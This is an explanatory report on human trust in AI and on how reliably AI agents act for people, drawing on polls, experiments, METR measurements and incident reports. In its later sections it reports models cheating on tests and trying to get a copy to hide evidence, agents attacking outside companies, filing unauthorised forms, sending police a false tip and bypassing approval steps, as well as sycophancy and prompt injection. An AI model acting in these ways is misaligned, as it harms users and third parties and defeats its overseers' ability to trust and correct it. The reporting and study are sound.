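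| Sending after approval | Read her inbox and send the replies she approves | Drafts in which she changed the wording but never a date, price or name, including awkward cases such as siblings swapping lessons | 15 minutes |
| Sending alone | Confirm moves to free slots, only to addresses on her list, and pass everything else to her | Approved replies of this kind that needed no changes, correct sorting of the emails it should pass to her, and safe handling of trick emails sent as tests | 8 minutes |

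The record for the last step is useful only if she read what she approved. If she approved each reply after two seconds, she hasn't learned whether the replies were good. She could guard against this by sometimes deciding on her own answer before looking at the agent's. How many good replies she needs depends on how much harm a bad one could do.

In the last step, the agent sends 24 of the 30 replies alone. She spends three minutes approving the other six and five minutes reading a log of the rest. This saves her only seven minutes a week compared with approving all 30, and it is the step that removes her chance to stop a bad email. A ten-minute delay before sending would restore some of that chance, but she might sensibly keep approving every reply. A chain of music schools with 3,000 such emails a week has more reason to take this step, because it would save 20 hours of approvals, minus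 the time its staff spend reading the log. Trust should therefore grow with use only while the next step is worth its risk.

### Whether a good record carries over

Months of rescheduling lessons are little evidence of how the agent will handle a trick, such as a hidden instruction to forward the teacher's whole inbox. The wholesaler's record of genuine invoices has the same limitation. The problem also arises with interns and other employees, since a dishonest bookkeeper may have a perfect record only because nobody has yet given her the chequebook.

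A supporter of gradual trust can reply that the amount of work the agent gets should depend on its record, while controls like Nadella's limit the harm it can do. This is a good reply only if the controls work. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned on 15 October that some agents had exceeded their permissions and accessed sensitive information in live systems, according to NDTV Profit.

Updates raise a different problem, because the supplier may replace the agent's model over a weekend, while an intern who comes back on Monday is the same person who left on Friday. The teacher could run the new version on last year's 1,200 emails and compare its replies with those she sent, or go back to approving every reply for a while. If the supplier changed the model every two months and she spent a month approving replies each time, the agent would work alone only half the time. She can do either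 check only if she knows the model has changed, so suppliers would have to announce updates or let customers keep the old version.

Speed and scale weaken the comparison further. An intern who misreads the calendar might send two wrong emails before a parent complains, while an agent could email all the parents within a minute. A cap of five emails an hour would fix that for one teacher. But thousands of teachers may use the same model, and a fault in it could affect all their pupils in the same week, whereas interns tend to make different mistakes at different times. Scale also helps, because those teachers could pool their records and find a rare fault that none would have found alone, though they would need a supplier or an outside body to collect the records honestly.

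Accountability is the hardest difference to fix. An intern's good record partly reflects a wish to protect a reputation and keep the job. An agent has neither at stake, and someone else has to answer for what it does. The National Payments Corporation of India is developing a registry to verify and monitor agents that make UPI payments, NDTV Profit reported, but liability questions remain open. A supplier could settle one of them by promising to refund any payment its agent made without permission. Jain would then risk less by connecting his credit card, and the supplier would lose money whenever its agent overstepped.

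## Whether people trust AI too much or too little

Jensen Huang thinks warnings have made the public too afraid of AI, while Sam Altman was surprised by how much people trusted ChatGPT. Each can point to evidence, since most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, and many people who use it accept its work without checking. To judge who is right, we have to distinguish worry from distrust, and what people say from what they do.

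### Why worry is not the same as distrust

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could imagine self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock, and he fears for his job because he expects those trucks to work.

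Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 25% of the first group also thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of the second. These groups are small, and people rated their own knowledge, but a group can clearly be both more worried about AI and more trusting of it.

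Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, even though their trust in its information hardly changed. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

When pollsters ask about trust, they usually ask about AI as a whole, which hides differences between tasks. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it little or not at all. When YouGov (2026) asked about particular tasks in the spring, 32% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% trusted it to make ethical ones.

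### The survey of 47 countries

In one of the largest international surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They found that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, a figure that Jersey Finance's *Global Study* also gives. At least a fifth of the respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

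The 46% combines answers about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, and AI in general. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of these topics. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, although the university team says it worked independently.

The figures are also nearly two years old, from a time when few people had used an AI agent. The same team ran a smaller survey in 17 countries in late 2022, so a third round could show whether trust has changed since agents became common. For now, the more recent evidence is mostly American.

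### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026 that all recruited people at random. In every survey, more people were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

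Roser notes that the ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now. Nearly all the growth in concern took place between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, so the summer's hacking incidents can't explain it. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52% in that year and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup (2026), which asked different questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then declined in 2026, especially among young adults.

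Other surveys have found much more favourable views of AI. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October, 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad. In the same month, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 46% had a favourable view of AI and 45% an unfavourable one.

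The answers people could choose from explain part of the difference. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The ABC poll offered no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side. Polls of registered voters show the same effect. In a March NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, so more than a quarter gave neither answer. A month later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable, so almost everyone chose a side.

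The table adds a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and a survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. The last column leaves out people who didn't take a side.

| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Positive share of those who took a side |
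|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Growing use in daily life | 9% | 52% | 15% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Effect on society | 11% | 39% | 22% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 39% | 32% |
| NBC News, February–March | AI in general | 26% | 46% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Effect on daily life | 34% | 55% | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Effect on society | 42% | 57% | 42% |
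| Fox News, April | AI in general | 43% | 54% | 44% |
| Navigator, October | AI in general | 46% | 45% | 51% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Effect on oneself | 50% | 49% | 51% |

The last column tends to rise as fewer people choose a middle answer. It would stay roughly constant if people with mixed feelings leaned each way in the same proportions as everyone else, so mild optimists are probably more likely than mild pessimists to choose a middle answer. Few Americans are enthusiastic about AI, but many will call it good if they have to choose.

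How a poll recruits people also affects its results. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anybody can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked people it had recruited at random, 3% did. Navigator has usually recruited from opt-in panels, which may be one reason its result was more favourable.

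Its figures also change quickly. In September, Navigator had found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce the 4-point rise in favourable views, but would be less likely to produce the 6-point fall in unfavourable ones. Between the two surveys, Trump met technology leaders at the White House and argued that companies should regulate themselves. The swing was largest among Republicans and older men, so some of it may reflect loyalty to Trump more than experience with AI.

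None of these results shows that Americans underrate AI's answers or its agents, because a person can think that AI harms society and still believe everything a chatbot tells them about their car.

### Using what one distrusts

In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of people used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called this contradiction "striking". But 49%, the largest group, said they could trust AI's information only some of the time, which fits how often assistants made errors in the European broadcasters' test. These people can sensibly use AI for research if they check what matters.

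But people who doubt AI in general often don't check its answers. As we saw, few people click through from a chatbot to its sources. Some people also rely on AI without having decided to. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries above search results, but only about half use chatbots. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours may take them from the summary without thinking about who or what wrote it.

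Students have given another reason for using AI they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some of the explanations were wrong. The students first saw them without source labels, then with correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another, so the researchers could hear how the supposed source affected their reasoning.

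The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. Instead they used AI, despite distrusting it, because it was private and always available. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but said there was no one else to ask at two in the morning. Another knew that AI made mistakes and admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

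Eight volunteers are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers asked students about their habits instead of observing them. Still, the interviews suggest that a warning might fail because a student may already believe that AI is unreliable. She might ask a person instead if she could do so anonymously, or if the AI helped her write a question for her teaching assistant, as Pal and colleagues propose.

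### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments give better evidence of what people do with advice, because the experimenter knows which advice is right. Two well-known sets of experiments from before ChatGPT reached opposite conclusions.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. The participants then chose whether to be paid according to a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

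Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, read some advice and then guessed again. Everybody read the same advice, but participants who were told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who were told it came from other people.

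The two findings are compatible, because participants had seen the model make mistakes in Dietvorst and colleagues' research but not in Logg and colleagues'. The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm, and Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for it when the alternative was the person's own estimate. People may therefore rely too much on a program at first, and too little after they have seen it make a mistake.

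Chatbot users are often in the first situation. A forecaster eventually learns how the students did, but someone who asks a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell may never find out that part of the answer was invented, and so have no reason to lose confidence in the chatbot.

Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts in their work. The professionals took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

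### When a wrong answer sounds right

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which can make errors harder to notice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

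Newer models would probably solve that problem. The result is still relevant because the same help improved work on one task and made it worse on another that may have looked no harder. The consultants were skilled and motivated, but they didn't know from experience where the model would fail.

The wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Some participants followed wrong answers despite the uncertain wording.

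Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A developer could therefore make a product seem more trustworthy by lengthening its explanations.

AI models can also gain unearned trust by flattering users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a model about a real quarrel of their own, those who used a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it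 more.

This result is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument because he expects customers to abandon agents that serve them badly. Someone who asks whether they were unfair to their sister may prefer the model that gives worse advice, and the sister has no say in which model they use.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents provide a more direct measure of reliance, because the software can record each decision a user makes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost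 anything.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

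This may be a sensible way to work, much like the piano teacher's move from approving every email to reading a log. But the comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Interrupting is also less useful when the harmful step takes a second and nobody can undo it.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. We need to know what share of dangerous requests people refuse, which is the second of the two rates that define appropriate reliance.

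Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. But low stakes can't easily explain why refusals became rarer, because the stakes didn't change. The testers may have come to trust the agent or just become bored, and either would lead a developer to approve the same command.

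Altman's decision to give Codex full access after two hours was therefore quite ordinary. Many developers do much the same, and those who keep permission requests switched on may be less protected than they think.

### Making people think first

People review some things more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans come up less often and describe what the agent is about to do in terms the user cares about. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. Asking fewer, more meaningful questions might therefore work better than constantly asking for approval.

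*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of slowing people down when they use advice from an AI. The 199 participants replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, and most had advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. Others had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these three designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. The piano teacher uses the third design when she decides on her own reply before reading the agent's.

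Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that follows its customers' ratings may remove the feature that protects them. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. An employer could require such a pause for important decisions, but users are unlikely to choose it. A pause before every decision would use up the time that AI saves.

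People who rely on AI too little need a different remedy. In later studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This helps when the model is better than the person and the adjustments are small, but it would not help a developer who already approves everything.

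### Where trust is too high and where it is too low

The strongest evidence of too much trust concerns people who supervise agents through long series of routine requests. A reviewer who lets through six out of seven dangerous commands provides very little supervision, even if they believe they are watching the agent closely.

Trust is also too high when people ask about subjects they don't know well enough to check, or when they want to hear that they are right. Most people aren't good judges of their own ability to spot mistakes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake, but 28% had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated, a figure that leaves out anyone who shared one and never found out.

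There is less evidence that people trust chatbots and agents too little, partly because help that people never asked for is harder to count. The clearest examples come from specialised tools with a known record. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. The question was hypothetical, but the 14% chose a reader they had been told to assume was less accurate, which is a clear case of underreliance.

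Whether the 81% are right depends on what the doctor does when she disagrees with the tool. Suppose the tool misreads 50 scans in 1,000, the doctor misreads 80, and they make the same mistake on 20 scans. If she always follows her own judgement, patients get 80 wrong readings, the same as without the tool. If she corrects 20 of the tool's other 30 errors and wrongly overrules it on 10 scans, they get 40 wrong readings, fewer than either would make alone. If she wrongly overrules it on 40 scans instead, they get 70, more than the 50 they would get from the tool alone.

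It is harder to say that people who avoid chatbots trust them too little. About half of American adults never use one, including roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Someone with nothing to ask a chatbot loses nothing by ignoring it, but a woman who struggles to write letters to her insurance company may be losing a good deal, especially if she avoids chatbots because she thinks they would get everything wrong. She could have a chatbot draft one letter, then read it herself before posting it, which would require very little trust.

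## Whether AI agents act reliably on people's behalf

If an AI agent also sends the woman's letter to her insurance company, she depends on it to write a good letter, to do so every time, and to do only what she asked. It shouldn't, for example, accept the insurer's first offer just to settle the matter. A competent agent may be erratic, and even one that is consistently competent may overstep. Researchers have measured competence much better than consistency, and much of the evidence about overstepping comes from accidents.

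### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of competence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent runs. METR times paid professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

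*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of the model behind the original ChatGPT at about 30 seconds and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three hours. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. That figure is rough because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also had a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours.

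METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months.

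The same models did badly at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The piano teacher's agent may therefore be excellent at finding a free slot on Thursday but poor at deciding whether a family that has missed three lessons deserves a refund.

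### What a success rate hides

The 80% time horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, but it is more relevant to delegation because few people would keep an assistant who failed half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview from METR's chart as four hours.

If the curve for Mythos Preview is of the type METR uses and runs exactly through 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, the model's odds of success are 16 divided by the number of hours the task would take a person. A one-hour task has odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of success. To reach 99%, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes, so the length of task a user can delegate depends heavily on how often they can tolerate failure.

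The ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 80% figure depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) explains in a January note that the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the published 80% time horizon can fall even if the model does short tasks as well as before.

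An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's limit, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. This is better for users than a 50% chance on every task, because they can find out which tasks the agent handles. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the inconsistent tasks, its chance of success on a task the user knows nothing about is 50%. After one success, the chance that it will succeed at the same task again is 83%, and after three in a row it is 94%.

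This works only for a job that stays the same. The piano teacher's emails differ from week to week, and an unusual one may be a new task for the agent. Even an agent that gets 99% of her emails right will get about 12 wrong in a year of 1,200, and she would have to read them all to find the mistakes.

### When the agent cheats on the test

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but could not settle on a figure. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case Sol found hidden material containing the expected answer.

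| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the figures are so far apart. An agent attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its 50% time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the five cheating attempts are excluded, it has solved three of five, or 60%, and its time horizon is longer than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the time horizon is longer still. In METR's actual tests, the way cheating was counted had the greatest effect on long tasks, where METR had little other data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6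 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the highest figure equals nearly seven working weeks, while the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them.

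METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, is the right one for someone deciding whether to delegate. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants a working program, not one that merely passes the tests. Cheating may even be worse than an open failure, because the programmer will think the job is done. The higher figures, which count cheating as success, are more relevant to someone worried about what a model could do if it turned against its makers, since getting around a hard test takes some skill.

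METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI had shared incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models appear much better behaved, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". Paying the wholesaler's invoices differs on nearly every point, since the agent deals with suppliers, draws on a limited bank balance, and can lose £9,000 through one wrong account number.

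OpenAI measured its agents on its own research work and, like METR, found rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous.

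Those rates are still far below what a time horizon of a working week would suggest. Some of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that a person with that knowledge may be up to ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, 40 hours of work would take four hours, which is close to the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time.

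It would not explain the gap at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of what METR's trend implies. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and broken tools. He is arguing against forecasts of fast progress and had to make several assumptions, so the exact ratio may be wrong. But if he is roughly right, messy work reduces agents' consistency more than their competence.

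Performance also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that between August and October the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction.

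OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. In September the company logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at public prices. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. OpenAI sells these agents and reports its own figures, but its researchers would have little reason to use tools that didn't help.

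Researchers can use agents heavily despite the low success rates because they can check the work. An agent that fails 54% of the time at a three-hour job still saves time if checking takes less than 83 minutes, by the formula used earlier for chatbots. A failed experiment uses some computing power and the researcher runs it again, but the same agent would be useless for paying suppliers.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

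Agents can overstep in ordinary ways. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, in thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but very bad at working out what the user wanted, so it often takes on more than the user intended. This is one commentator's impression. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reported that a founder named Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The agent did the task he gave it, and he might have avoided the problem by telling it his budget.

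The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but nobody had asked them to work together or to attack an outside company, so Yann LeCun's claim that they did exactly what people asked is only partly right.

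On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. One of the models, Mythos 5, released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones at least three months later.

In October Anthropic disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on federal, state and local government websites, where they filled out visa applications. The agents also sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. Filling out a form takes no hacking skills, and an agent that does someone's paperwork will use the same kinds of website. The harm is also harder to measure than that of a break-in, because a detective may spend days on a false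 lead without suspecting that a machine invented it.

All these agents were working for AI companies, often in tests that gave them more freedom than a customer's agent would have, so we can't assume that a shopping agent would do the same. But the companies had more expertise and better records than their customers, and OpenAI still took a week to connect its own agents with the attack. A customer whose agent misused a website would probably learn of it from the website's owner.

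### The British test

An accident shows that something can happen, but measuring how often it happens requires running agents many times and recording what they do. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, did this with 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%.

The 19 unsanctioned actions came in clusters, and runs that had any averaged almost two, so dividing 19 by 122 to report a rate of 16% would be misleading. The clustering may mean that an agent that has overstepped once is more likely to do so again, which gives a user who notices a minor unsanctioned action a reason to stop the agent before it takes a more serious one.

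AISI gave the agents access to the internet and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous behaviour. This was a sensible way to find out what the models themselves tend to do, because the classifiers could have hidden those tendencies by blocking bad actions. But the 8% figure does not measure how often an agent would take an unsanctioned action for a customer using a finished product with its protections on.

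The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because the protections work and most errands are simple. For some users it could be higher than a laboratory would expect, because they give vague instructions and send agents to websites that criminals have prepared. To find out, AISI or someone else would have to repeat the test with the product as sold and the errands people actually give it. The July test does show that overstepping can be reproduced and doesn't happen only in freak accidents.

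### Incidents without a denominator

News reports can't fill this gap. CBS News' *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts* cites an Axios report that some banks had found agents apparently taking actions that customers had not specifically authorised. Without knowing how many agents used those banks or how many actions they took, we can't tell how common such cases were.

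We can't calculate a failure rate from Gary Marcus's figure of tens of thousands of incidents without knowing the number of tasks. The figure also depends on what we count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if we count each agent that took part.

Many failures also go unreported. Suppose people give a popular agent 15 million tasks a month and newspapers report 30 mishaps. That looks like one failure in 500,000 tasks. But if newspapers report only one mishap in 1,000, there were really 30,000 mishaps, or one in every 500 tasks. The number of stories doesn't show which rate is right. An increase wouldn't either, since it might only mean that more people had begun using agents or that journalists had become more interested in them.

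A failure rate per task can also mislead when some failures do much more harm than others. If an agent sorts a million receipts and transfers one pension, misfiling a receipt and losing the pension each count as one failure in 1,000,001 tasks, though only losing the pension would be ruinous. A useful record would therefore report reading, writing, paying and deleting separately, and state how much harm each failure did.

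AI companies could supply much of this information. OpenAI already measures its agents' work in workdays, so it could also report how many incidents it found per 1,000 agent-workdays and how thoroughly it looked for them. Banks could do the same for agents' payments, if they can tell them apart from payments customers make themselves.

### What people hand to personal agents

Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse, which can read its user's email and book a trip, has been downloaded more than five million times, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* OpenAI sells a rival called Dots, and a start-up offers another called Instinct.

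Some users have had very good results with AI agents. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm in New York, lets Muse and another agent search his inbox for receipts and list his subscriptions. He told CBS News, in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, that within ten minutes they had found several he wasn't using. He thinks the work would have taken him hours, if he had ever done it. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes a mother in Texas who had Muse organise her son's birthday party at a paintball venue. Muse sent each parent the form to sign and told them what the children should wear.

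Shane Mac, who runs a start-up, had used an agent since August without trouble when it posted his bank balances to his company's work chat. He had given it read-only access to his accounts, which people often consider safe. This prevented the agent from moving his money, but it could still share his balances because it also had permission to post messages. An agent can reveal anything it can read in any place it can write, so a user who approves each connection separately may never consider what the connections allow in combination.

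Annica Benning, who works in communications, says her Instinct agent functions perfectly 90% of the time. Its mistakes include booking a dinner for an evening when it had information that she had other plans, and buying a bikini she had not approved. The agent normally asked for approval before charging her card, but it paid for the bikini with store credit, which the approval step did not cover. At that error rate, someone who gives an agent ten errands a week would have to sort out about one of them. The agent may still be worth using for a restaurant booking that the user can cancel.

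An agent can also fail its user because a criminal has manipulated it. Criminals can hide instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads them may obey them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong of the security firm Cloudsine tried it in a simulated bank, and the agent redirected the money, although his team hadn't considered the system especially vulnerable. One simulated success doesn't show how often real attacks work, but unlike an ordinary error, a successful attack can be repeated against everyone who uses the same agent.

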